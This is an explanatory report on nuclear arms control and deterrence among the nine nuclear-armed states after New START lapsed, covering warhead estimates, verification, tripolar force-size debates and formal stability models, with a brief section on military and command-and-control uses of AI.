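# Nuclear arms control and crisis management among several powers armed with AI

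## Nuclear arms control for two, and the states it left out

In nuclear arms control, rival states agree to limit their nuclear weapons, tell each other what they hold, and allow some checking of what they declare. Nine states hold such weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, often called the P5. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

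Nearly all binding limits on the number of nuclear weapons have been agreed between Washington and Moscow alone. START I (1991) allowed each side 6,000 warheads on long-range systems. SORT, a short treaty of 2002, lowered the ceiling to 2,200, and New START (2010) lowered it to 1,550. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count kept at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), puts the world total at roughly 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026, down from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986. Most of that fall came in the 1990s, so the later treaties deserve less credit for it than officials tend to give them. New START lapsed on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now caps the arsenal of any of the nine nuclear-armed states.

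### First strikes, second strikes and two kinds of stability

A *first strike* is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. An example is a surprise salvo against all of the opponent's missile silos, submarine ports and bomber bases.

*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The usual example is a submarine on patrol, whose crew can still fire after its home ports have been destroyed. Britain relies on submarines alone to deliver its nuclear weapons.

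*Counterforce* means targeting an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities or economy. A warhead is a counterforce weapon if it is aimed at a missile silo, but not if it is aimed at a steelworks. Counterforce plans need many accurate weapons, because the list of targets grows with the opponent's arsenal.

*Crisis stability* is a condition in which no state gains by striking first during a crisis. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in silos, and one arriving warhead destroys a silo four times out of five. If every missile carries a single warhead, a state that fires all 100 can expect to destroy 80 silos, leaving it with no missiles and its opponent with 20. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can aim two at each silo using only 20 missiles. It keeps the other 80 and should expect about four of its opponent's missiles to survive. Both governments can calculate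 this, so each has a reason to fire first in a crisis.

*Arms-race stability* is a condition in which no state gains by building more weapons. If a state's submarines are safe at sea, a rival can add land-based missiles for years and gain little, because the missiles can't destroy the submarines. But a rival that plans for counterforce, meaning strikes on the other side's nuclear weapons, has a reason to want more warheads whenever the other side builds a silo, because each new silo is another target.

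The same build-up can strengthen crisis stability while weakening arms-race stability. China has loaded missiles into three large new silo fields and is developing an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, interpret China's recent deployments as an effort to strengthen its second-strike capability. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that US advocates of a larger force cite the same deployments as grounds for loading more American warheads.

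### How New START worked

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in Prague on 8 April 2010. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and gave each side seven years to come under three ceilings, which the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* sets out as follows:

- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, strategic here meaning carried by long-range missiles and heavy bombers.
- 700 deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers with nuclear missions.
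- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in all, deployed or not. This ceiling was there to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could fill quickly if the treaty broke down.

Within these limits each side could arrange its forces as it liked. For missiles, the parties counted the actual number of re-entry vehicles, each of which carries one warhead back through the atmosphere. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its aircraft, so an inspector would have found none to count. SIPRI and FAS instead count the weapons stored at bomber bases, which is why their independent estimates of deployed warheads run above 1,550.

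The treaty did not cover warheads in central storage or short-range nuclear weapons. The Obama administration later proposed talks on all warheads, and Russia refused.

Verification had several layers. Twice a year each side gave the other a database of its forces, including the total number of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. Frequent notifications kept the data up to date between these exchanges. Russia, for instance, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so the Americans knew when to look with their satellites. Each missile and bomber also carried its own identifying mark.

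Each side could also carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed forces and eight at sites that held only non-deployed systems. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes the procedure at a missile base. The hosts declared how many re-entry vehicles were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened it so that the inspectors could count its re-entry vehicles. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

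Ten missiles a year is a small sample of several hundred, but checking them can still reveal cheating. If one side had overloaded a tenth of its missiles, ten random picks would have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one of them in a single year. Satellites alone could not detect the overloading, because they cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

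For a decade the United States and Russia made heavy use of New START's verification system. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that each completed all 18 inspections in the first year and that the two exchanged some 1,800 notifications. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to the American Society of International Law's *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). A joint commission, due to meet at least twice a year, dealt with complaints and technical questions.

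### Why it suited two roughly equal states

*What comes after New START?*, an analysis from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, points out that American and Russian agreements have generally rested on equality. Equal limits are easy to defend at home when the two forces are already similar. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads on 540 missiles and bombers. Six months later, the United States reported 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers. Neither country had to accept a visibly inferior position, and each gave the other the same access that it received.

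The size of the arsenals also helped, because states with large arsenals can tolerate a counting error that would alarm a state with a small one. The State Department concluded in January 2025 that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024. It called this a serious compliance concern but did not find that Russian non-compliance threatened American national security. An excess of 50 warheads, for example, would be about 3 percent of the 1,550 limit but more than a fifth of Britain's whole stockpile.

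Reciprocity was also simple with only two parties. When Russia stopped supplying data in 2023, the United States withheld its own, and no other state lost anything it was entitled to.

### How the treaty came apart

In March 2020 the two governments jointly halted inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and inspections never resumed. In February 2021 they extended the treaty to 5 February 2026, the full five years its text allowed. The United States ended its side of the pause in June 2022 and announced in August that it intended to inspect. Russia responded by exempting all its facilities from inspection, saying that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors at home. The United States replied that the exemption clause covered particular conditions at particular sites, not an entire country. In November Russia postponed a meeting of the joint commission four days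 before it was due to open.

Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The Russian Foreign Ministry said the country would observe the treaty's numerical limits and keep announcing ballistic missile launches, but data exchanges and the treaty's other notifications stopped. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in March and its notifications in June. From then on, each side had to rely on its own intelligence to assess the other's forces.

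Without inspections and data, the U.S. State Department still had high confidence that Russia undertook no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But it could no longer determine whether the Russian total was slightly above or slightly below 1,550. By the department's own account, inspections and data would have reduced this doubt but not eliminated it.

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides observe New START's central limits for one more year, but his offer included no verification. Donald Trump at first called it a "good idea", but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States never formally replied. On the day the treaty lapsed, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", and his officials said it should cover all Russian warheads and address China's build-up. China declined to join disarmament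 negotiations "at this stage". A later section discusses its terms.

Six days later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did. The press reported an informal six-month understanding. Asked about it on 17 February, the American assistant secretary of state Christopher Yeaw replied, "I know of no such agreement" (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026). At that point, restraint depended on a conditional Russian statement and the absence of any American order to expand.

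RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) argues that an immediate arms race is unlikely, because the United States and Russia trust their second-strike forces more than they did in the Cold War. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, told the Senate that if the United States began to expand, Russia could move ahead quickly by loading extra warheads onto existing missiles. SIPRI estimates that the United States has about 1,830 strategic warheads in storage and Russia roughly 810, so her worry must be about how fast Russia could load warheads rather than how many it has in reserve. These views are compatible, since neither government needs more warheads to be able to retaliate, and either could still add them quickly if it thought the other had begun.

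### The nine arsenals

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The stockpile is the set of warheads the military could use, and the total adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The American deployed figure includes 100 to 120 short-range bombs in Europe. The last column draws on both SIPRI and FAS.

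| State | Stockpile | Of which deployed | Total with retired warheads | Direction of the stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 | Roughly stable, possibly rising |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 | Stable or falling slowly |
| China | 620 | 34 | 620 | Rising, faster than any other |
| France | 290 | 280 | 370 | Stable so far; Macron ordered an increase in March 2026 |
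| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 225 | Unchanged in 2025; growth expected under a higher ceiling of 260 |
| India | 190 | 12 | 190 | Rising slightly |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 170 | Unchanged in 2025; growth expected |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 90 | Stable |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | 60 | Rising |
| **All nine** | **9,745** | **4,012** | **12,187** | **Stockpiles rising, total falling** |

These figures call for some caution. Kristensen and Korda also write the FAS count, so the two institutions' agreement is not independent confirmation. The American number has a firm basis because Washington declassified the size of its stockpile as of September 2023 (3,748 warheads). Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan publish nothing on their totals. Britain stopped disclosing its numbers in 2021, and France did the same in 2026.

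Usable stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in the year to January 2026. Some 90 of these are in the estimate for Russia and mainly reflect a reassessment of older short-range forces rather than new production. The other 40 or so are from China, India and North Korea. The world total still fell, but only because the United States and Russia kept dismantling retired warheads.

China matters most for what comes next, and its future warhead numbers are the hardest to predict. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) could match the Pentagon's present count of over 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They consider the 2030 projection feasible, and China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads. But American forecasts have been too high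 before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the actual number in the low 200s. Even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile.

The deployed column shows much of the reason New START could never have fitted some nuclear states. The United States and Russia deploy about 44 percent of their combined stockpile, and Britain and France nearly 80 percent of theirs. China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea together hold about 1,130 warheads but deploy perhaps 46, or about 4 percent, and keep the rest in storage. A treaty that counts only deployed warheads would count almost none of theirs.

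### Artificial intelligence among the nine

The nuclear powers rank differently in AI than in warheads. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and training one takes very large numbers of specialised chips. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba work at or close to that level. France has a smaller developer, Mistral, and Britain hosts the headquarters of Google's main AI laboratory. Developers in Russia, India and Israel work on a more modest scale, and nothing comparable is publicly known in Pakistan or North Korea. Russia therefore has the most warheads but is second-tier in AI, while China is a distant third in warheads and the closest competitor to the United States in AI.

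More states use AI in their militaries than develop frontier models. The United States has applied image-recognition software to drone footage since Project Maven began in 2017, and Israel's army has acknowledged using software that proposes targets in Gaza. Britain and France have included AI in the defence cooperation that accompanies their nuclear pact of July 2025. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that machine learning now contributes to many systems for nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, computers and links through which governments warn, order and restrain their nuclear forces. They assume that it is used for support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. Secrecy in all nine nuclear-armed states makes this hard to confirm, and Kristensen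 and Korda give no breakdown by country.

Openly released models narrow the gap between states that can train their own and states that cannot. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt the model without asking the developer. A Pakistani or North Korean programme can skip the most expensive step, but it still needs chips to run the model at scale, engineers to fit it into military systems, and data on the forces it wants to watch. The gap should therefore close sooner in tasks such as writing code, translating intercepts or sorting images than in finding submarines or mobile launchers, where a state without good satellites and sonar has little data to give the model.

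## How many weapons are enough against two rivals

New START could set equal ceilings because only two states had to accept them. If China's arsenal approaches the size of the American and Russian ones, each of the three governments will have to decide whether to match one rival, both combined, or neither. American analysts have argued about this since 2021, when satellite images revealed China's new silo fields. Their proposals for the American force range from about 650 deployed warheads to 3,500.

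### Why three states cannot all have parity

Parity here means having at least as many weapons as the opposing side. Two states can both have it if they hold equal numbers. Now call the arsenals of three states A, B and C. Suppose the first state wants to match the other two combined, and the second state wants the same:

A ≥ B + C

B ≥ A + C

Adding the two conditions gives A + B ≥ A + B + 2C, which reduces to 0 ≥ 2C. That is true only if the third state has no weapons, so at most one of three armed states can match its two rivals combined.

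Suppose the United States, Russia and China each have 1,550 deployed warheads, and the United States doubles its force to 3,100 to match the other two combined. Russia now faces 4,650 American and Chinese warheads and would have to triple its own force to match them. If it did, the United States would face 6,200, and the race would continue even though China had added no warheads. The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich called this problem a "Red Queen's arms race" in *The New Nuclear Age* (2022), an essay that the Hudson Institute republished. The name refers to the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

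In the February 2023 speech that suspended New START, Putin said that the British and French arsenals had to be considered together with the American one. By estimates for January 2026, Russia's stockpile of 4,400 warheads is slightly larger than the three Western states' combined 4,215. The American stockpile of 3,700 is 1,320 short of the 5,020 that Russia and China hold together. If the United States added enough warheads to close that gap, Russia would be 1,135 behind the three Western states. Krepinevich adds that Russia could claim to need a larger arsenal than either the United States or China, because it has to deter two rivals with much bigger populations. He doubts that Washington or Beijing would accept that claim.

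### What would survive an attack by both rivals

A government doesn't need parity if enough of its weapons would survive the worst attack it can expect. Suppose the United States has 1,550 warheads, with 45 percent (about 698) on submarines that no attacker can find and the other 852 in silos. An attacker fires two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. About 4 percent of the silos survive, as in the earlier example of 100 silos. That leaves 34 warheads in silos and 698 at sea, for a total of 732.

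A second attacker then fires two more warheads at every silo. A silo survives only if all four warheads aimed at it fail (0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent), so about one silo-based warhead remains and the total falls to 699. The second attacker destroys only 33 more U.S. warheads because the first had already destroyed nearly everything that either could hit.

Such attacks also use many warheads. If each silo holds one warhead, each attacker has to fire about 1,700, which is more than New START allowed it to deploy. The real target is smaller, since the United States keeps 400 missiles in silos. The Hudson Institute's *Nuclear Ethics* estimates that Russia would need 800 to 1,000 highly accurate warheads to destroy them. Russia would use up much of its best force and still face the American submarines.

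The result depends almost entirely on those submarines. If the attackers could also destroy half of the warheads at sea, about 350 would survive the joint attack, and if they could destroy all of them, only about one would. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) explains that American planners try not to rely on submarines alone, partly because Soviet submarines were vulnerable for long periods of the Cold War. A later section asks whether AI could make submarines easier to track.

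Whether 699 warheads are enough depends on how much damage it takes to deter an attack. In 1964 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that 400 surviving weapons could destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, an ability he called *assured destruction*. If the United States needs 400 for each rival, 699 is about 100 too few. Lieber and Press think about 100 would deter either rival from attacking American cities, which would leave about 500 to spare. Nobody can test how many are needed, but McNamara's standard seems very demanding, since it is hard to imagine a Chinese or Russian leader who would accept the loss of 100 cities but not of 400.

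### Is a three-way balance less stable?

Krepinevich argues that deterring two rivals could take a larger American force than deterring one. He assumes that a force of 1,550 warheads would have 400 left after a surprise attack by one rival. If China attacked and the United States used all 400 to retaliate, it would have nothing left to deter Russia. It would therefore need 800 surviving warheads, which he reasons would arguably take a force of 3,100. Russia and China would be unlikely to accept such a force without expanding their own.

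The doubling follows only if a fixed share of the force survives an attack. A government that wants 400 more surviving warheads can put 400 more on submarines already at sea, and Lieber and Press estimate that the American boats typically on patrol could carry 500 to 1,000 more. Krepinevich concedes that submarines might provide an assured-destruction force, but he argues that they eventually have to return to base, where an enemy could destroy them. That is true, but a submarine can stay at sea for weeks after an attack, which gives a government ample time to retaliate.

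His argument about crises is harder to answer. He draws on Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy and described the fear of being "a poor second for not going first". Two gunfighters may both prefer not to shoot, but each is tempted to draw if he thinks the other is about to. Krepinevich thinks a third gunfighter is more likely to increase that temptation than to reduce it, even though whoever fires uses up ammunition and becomes an easier target for the third. If American leaders believed that a Chinese attack was coming, they would fear both the direct losses and being left weaker against Russia, and both fears would push them towards striking first.

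*Tripolar Instability* (Litwak, 2023) argues that the political setting makes this worse. Most Cold War clashes took place in regions where neither superpower had vital interests. But Russia regards Ukraine as vital, and China regards Taiwan as vital, so a crisis over either could quickly involve the nuclear forces of a state that feels unable to back down.

Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023), in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*, reply that analysts have "greatly exaggerated" the danger of two nuclear peers. They argue that the United States could absorb a simultaneous Russian and Chinese attack and still inflict catastrophic damage on both countries. According to Stevenson's *The Three Bomb Problem*, they also claim that one American submarine carries enough warheads for assured destruction. They agree with Krepinevich that the three states cannot escape an arms race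 if they all keep planning to destroy each other's nuclear forces. They propose that the United States give up that aim.

Glaser and his co-authors have the stronger case about a disarming attack as long as submarines stay hidden. Krepinevich also worries that a rival with many more surviving warheads might coerce a weakened United States or its allies. If hundreds of American warheads could still reach the rival's cities, it is not obvious what the rival's extra warheads would add to its threat. But allies might doubt that Washington would risk its own cities for theirs, and calculating how many warheads would survive cannot remove that doubt.

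### Why planners still want more warheads

Counterforce doctrine is the main reason a second rival raises the number of weapons the United States needs. Current American policy forbids deliberately targeting civilians, so planners choose military targets even for retaliation after an attack on American cities. Lieber and Press call this a "hidden driver" of the size of the arsenal. If China adds 350 missile silos and planners want two warheads for each, the United States needs 700 warheads for them. Most of the silos are probably empty, but the United States still needs all 700 warheads unless it can tell which silos those are.

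Planners also want to be able to strike these targets after a first strike on the United States. In the illustration above, a little under half of the American force survives. If the new warheads survived at the same rate, the United States would have to add about 1,500 to have 700 left. Lieber and Press don't attempt a full calculation, but they mention adding one to two thousand warheads from the reserve as the easiest way to expand. The 400 silo-based missiles could carry 400 of them and submarines most of the rest, and no treaty now prevents this.

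James Acton, one of Glaser's co-authors, thinks these extra warheads would achieve very little. In *Two Myths about Counterforce* (Acton, 2023), he argues that Chinese and Russian forces are too survivable for an American strike to meaningfully limit the damage to the United States. Under the same assumptions as before, 700 American warheads used against 350 Chinese silos would leave about 14 missiles, along with any submarines and truck-mounted missiles that the United States failed to find. Those 14 missiles could destroy 14 American cities. Fear of such a strike could also push China or Russia to use nuclear weapons early in a conventional war.

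Green and Long dispute the technical claim. In reply to an earlier article by Glaser and Fetter, they argue that the United States could limit the damage from a Chinese attack far more effectively than Glaser and Fetter think, even in a long arms race. Much of the disagreement is about how well American sensors can find mobile missiles, and most of the evidence on that is secret.

Others object on moral grounds to giving up counterforce. Payne, Harvey and colleagues (2023), in *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for Tripolar Deterrence*, argue that the alternative is to target cities on purpose. Acton denies this and proposes targeting conventional forces and the industries that support a war. American war plans probably include both categories already, so planners could start by removing all other targets. He also points out that a large counterforce strike would kill tens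 of millions of people anyway, because many of its targets are in or near cities. Beijing is 700 kilometres from the nearest of China's three new silo fields, but it is typically downwind of all of them.

A second reason for wanting more warheads is the need to hold some back. After a Russian attack, the United States might hesitate to use its surviving weapons because China could then strike it. Strategists call this the problem of the "third man in". Suppose 732 warheads survive and the United States fires two at each of 300 Russian military targets. It has 132 left to deter China. If it instead answers an attack on its cities by firing 100 warheads at Russian cities, it has 632 left. The seriousness of the problem therefore depends on the choice of targets, so Lieber and Press recommend threatening cities in retaliation for the most extreme attacks. They would keep counterforce for other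 cases, such as disarming North Korea, and believe that current and planned forces could serve both purposes.

Planners also fear that a war with one rival would encourage the other to attack. Russia, for example, might attack a NATO member while the United States was fighting China over Taiwan. This is much easier to imagine than a joint disarming strike, which Lieber and Press consider extremely unlikely because Russia and China would have to trust each other with their most sensitive secrets. It is less clear that more strategic warheads are the right response, because a second war would first strain the conventional forces the United States could send.

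Congress asked the Strategic Posture Commission, a group of 12 Republicans and Democrats, to review these questions. It met from July 2022 to August 2023 and reached a consensus, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its report, *America's Strategic Posture* (2023), concluded that the United States had to change its strategy and forces to meet threats from both rivals between 2027 and 2035. The central finding, quoted in The Washington Times (2023), was that the country needs a nuclear force "either larger in size, different in composition, or both". The commission also wanted more long-range conventional weapons. It warned against dismissing opportunistic or simultaneous aggression as improbable, since failing to prepare for it could make it more likely.

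In *Strategic Posture Commission Report Calls for Broad Nuclear Buildup*, critics at the Federation of American Scientists replied that China might respond to American and Russian increases by enlarging its own arsenal. The United States would then face more weapons and feel as short of its own as before. Official opinion was also divided. Stevenson reports that a study for the State Department, published in the same month as the commission's report, found less cause for concern. Four months earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States did not need to outnumber Russia and China combined to deter them.

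The table compares several views of what the American force should be able to do. It includes a proposal from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2024) and a paper by Greg Weaver for the Atlantic Council. The highest figure comes from Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official whom Lieber and Press cite.

| Source | What the force must do | Deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security | Retaliate with a small number of survivable weapons | About 650 |
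| Glaser and colleagues | Inflict catastrophic damage on both rivals after a joint attack | Existing force is enough |
| Lieber and Press | Disarm small arsenals; threaten the cities of large rivals in extreme cases | Current and planned levels |
| Weaver, for the Atlantic Council | Deter large and limited attacks by both rivals | Possibly more than 1,550 |
| Krepinevich (thought experiment) | Keep 400 survivors for each rival | 3,100 |
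| Miller, cited by Lieber and Press | Threaten the forces and leadership of both rivals at once | Up to 3,500 |

These analysts have similar information about the Chinese and Russian arsenals. They disagree about how many weapons are enough mostly because they want American weapons to be able to destroy different targets.

### Formal models of three-way deterrence

In the 1980s RAND researchers developed a way to calculate when a crisis might tempt one of two superpowers to attack. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compares the damage a country would suffer if it struck first with the damage it could suffer if it waited. Suppose a country would suffer 60 units of damage if it struck first, because the enemy would retaliate with its remaining weapons, and 100 if the enemy struck first. A leader who sees a 40 percent chance of an enemy attack expects 40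 units of damage from waiting, and so waits. Above a 60 percent chance, striking first looks less damaging.

A third armed state changes the expected losses from both waiting and striking first. If each of two rivals has an independent 40 percent chance of attacking, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent. Waiting now has an expected loss of 64, so striking first, with a loss of 60, looks better, as Krepinevich fears. But a country that attacks one rival has fewer weapons left to deter the other. If that raises the loss from striking first to 70, waiting is better again. Small changes in these invented numbers reverse the answer, and no leader in a real crisis would know the true values.

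Best and Bracken (1995), in *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, modelled the incentives of all the major nuclear powers in every possible coalition. The model includes each country's offensive weapons, how many of them are vulnerable, its defences and the national assets it stands to lose. With two states there are two possible attacks, one in each direction. With three there are 12 ways for one or more states to attack one or more of the others, and with five there are 180.

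Best and Bracken studied the effect of American and Russian missile defences. Between two states, defences usually make a first strike more tempting, because the attacker has to stop only the missiles that survive. But among several states, small to medium-sized defences reduced the total incentive to strike first across all coalitions. American and Russian incentives rose, while those of the other countries fell.

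This is a useful warning against applying two-state results to a larger group, but it is of little help in judging today's rivalry among the United States, Russia and China. A total over all coalitions can improve while the most dangerous pair becomes more likely to fight. In 1995 China had a small arsenal, like Britain and France, but a China with more than 1,000 warheads might respond to defences more as the United States and Russia did in the model. *Multipolar nuclear stability* (1998) still described the effect of additional armed states as not well understood.

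Game theorists have also studied three-person duels, or *truels*. In one version, which the Wolfram Demonstrations Project illustrates, the players fire in turn from the weakest shot to the strongest. Suppose the first hits one time in three, the second two times in three, and the third every time. The weakest player does best to miss on purpose. If he kills the strongest, the second player shoots at him next, but if he misses, the second player has to fire at the strongest, who would otherwise kill the second player. Missing on purpose gives the weakest player a 40 percent chance of being the last survivor, compared with 38 percent for the second player and 22 percent for the strongest. If the weakest player aimed at the strongest instead, his chance would fall to 31 percent.

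A truel, or three-way duel, does not show that China, as the weakest player, would gain from a fight between the other two, because a player who is hit in a truel cannot fire back, while nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000) also found that truels have dramatically different outcomes depending on whether the players are assumed to act alone or to be able to make binding agreements. Applied to nuclear strategy, this would mean that the danger to the United States depends on how far Russia and China can trust each other's promises, which is a political judgement outside the model.

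### Do build-ups provoke build-ups?

Both sides of the force-size debate make assumptions about how rivals react. In the Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022), Matthew Kroenig, a former Pentagon adviser, found little sign that states since the Cold War have added nuclear weapons because a rival had done so. The United States is replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers mainly because they are old. Russia began to modernise before either the United States or China had started to build up. China kept a small arsenal for decades while the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads, which is probably the best evidence against the idea that states automatically match their rivals.

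Kroenig allows some exceptions. In 2018 the United States announced a low-yield warhead for submarine-launched missiles and a new nuclear cruise missile, both in response to Russia's short-range weapons. Russia seems to have developed some unusual weapons, including hypersonic missiles, because of American missile defences.

China's current build-up is the hardest case to judge. Kroenig considers four explanations: protecting the arsenal from an American first strike, a move to counterforce, cover for a conventional attack on Taiwan, and Xi Jinping's wish for the forces of a superpower. He doubts the first because the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, almost 20 years before the new silos appeared, and because silos are easy to hit.

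Neither objection is decisive. A single silo is easy to hit, but an attacker would need about 700 warheads to target 350 of them. China may also have been reacting to gradual improvements in American accuracy, sensors and defences, which would explain the delay. Stevenson cites a 2019 article by three Chinese scholars in a military journal, which reported concern in Beijing that new American systems could give the United States "a monopolistic strategic advantage". He also cites research by Taylor Fravel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two Norwegian scholars, who see China's actions as a response to threatening changes in American strategy. Kroenig's evidence counts strongly against the idea that states match each other warhead for warhead, but less so against the idea that they react to threats to their ability to retaliate.

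Kroenig expects more pressure in future. He recommends a modest increase in the American arsenal and thinks any arms race that followed would be less dangerous than a failure of deterrence. Vipin Narang and Pranay Vaddi take a similar view in *In Denial?*, a published exchange with Gallucci about American strategy. They accept that presidents have to consider the risk of a race, but say China and Russia are the ones expanding or introducing destabilising weapons.

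Russia's reaction to an American increase has become easier to predict since New START ended, because an increase would release Russia from Lavrov's conditional promise to stay within the old limits. China has made no such promise. It could answer a larger American force with more warheads, or decide that the silos and submarines it is already building are enough.

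## How one rivalry drives arsenals elsewhere

China's decisions about its arsenal will also matter to India and, through India, to Pakistan. *The Strategic Chain* (Einhorn and Sidhu, 2017) describes Pakistan as responding to India, India to both Pakistan and China, and China to both India and the United States. The report followed a 15-month Brookings Institution project in which former officials and scholars from the four countries met three times. Two neighbours in this chain have trouble agreeing on restraint because at least one of them is also arming against another country.

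Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist at George Mason University, calls the underlying problem a *security trilemma*. In the Los Angeles Times' *How to keep future cold wars cold* (2014), he defined it as a situation in which a state makes a third state feel insecure by defending itself against a rival. The third state may have had no part in the original quarrel. The better-known security dilemma involves only two states, each of which feels threatened by the other's defensive measures.

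In an example with invented numbers, state A buys 40 interceptors because state B has ten missiles. If each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting, A can fire four at each of B's missiles and expect fewer than one to get through. State C has 100 missiles and expects 20 of them to survive a first strike by A. A could fire two interceptors at each survivor, and on average only five would get through. To get 20 through again, C needs 40 survivors, so it has to double its force to 200. State D, which borders C and was not concerned about A's interceptors, now faces twice as many missiles.

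C could instead add decoys, hide more of its missiles, or decide that five arriving warheads are enough to deter A. Because each state chooses how to react, showing that such a chain exists in the real world requires evidence for each link.

### From Washington to Islamabad

Zhao Tong, who wrote the Brookings project's paper on China, said Beijing worried most about American missile defences and fast long-range conventional missiles. Some Chinese experts described a past policy of "uncertain retaliation", under which an attacker could never be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon. Zhao saw China moving towards a force that would be certain to survive an attack.

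In November 2025, China's government published a white paper on arms control, its first full statement on the subject since analysts found the new silo fields. It accused the United States of deliberately blurring the line between missile defence and strategic offence. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, the government neither acknowledged its build-up nor explicitly explained it. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) quotes a passage in which Beijing claims that it has never joined a nuclear arms race and never will. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* notes that the Chinese government lists missile penetration among the abilities it wants to improve, and connects this with American missile defence plans. Beijing's complaint is on record, but it is an inference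 that this concern led it to build several hundred silos.

India has been more open about China. After its nuclear tests of May 1998, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to Bill Clinton that India bordered a nuclear-armed state it had fought a war with, plainly meaning China. India has since developed the Agni-V, a missile with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres. It hardly needs that range for Pakistan, which its shorter-range missiles already cover. In the Brookings paper on India, Rajesh Rajagopalan expected slow improvements for at least two more decades because India could not yet reach all of China from its south. This supports a link between China and India's choice of missiles, but it doesn't show that India is adding warheads because China has built silos.

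Pakistan's government says openly that it is reacting to India. It tested nuclear weapons about two weeks after India's 1998 tests. In January 2017 it first tested the Ababeel, a missile designed to carry several warheads, and its military said the purpose was to keep Pakistani missiles effective against missile defences in the region. Syed Muhammad Ali, who wrote the paper on Pakistan for Einhorn and Sidhu, argued that India's most advanced missiles would be more useful against Pakistan than against China. If Pakistani planners believe this, they would see an Indian missile built for China as a threat to Pakistan.

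Some Pakistani weapons are meant to counter a different threat, India's conventional forces. Ali links the short-range Nasr missile to "Cold Start", an Indian army idea for quickly seizing a little Pakistani territory with conventional forces. Rajagopalan says the Indian government never gave the idea the support it needed and has disavowed it, while Ali points to India's mobile formations and forward bases as evidence that it is real. Whichever of them is right, an Indian promise to build fewer nuclear weapons would not remove Pakistan's reason for having the Nasr.

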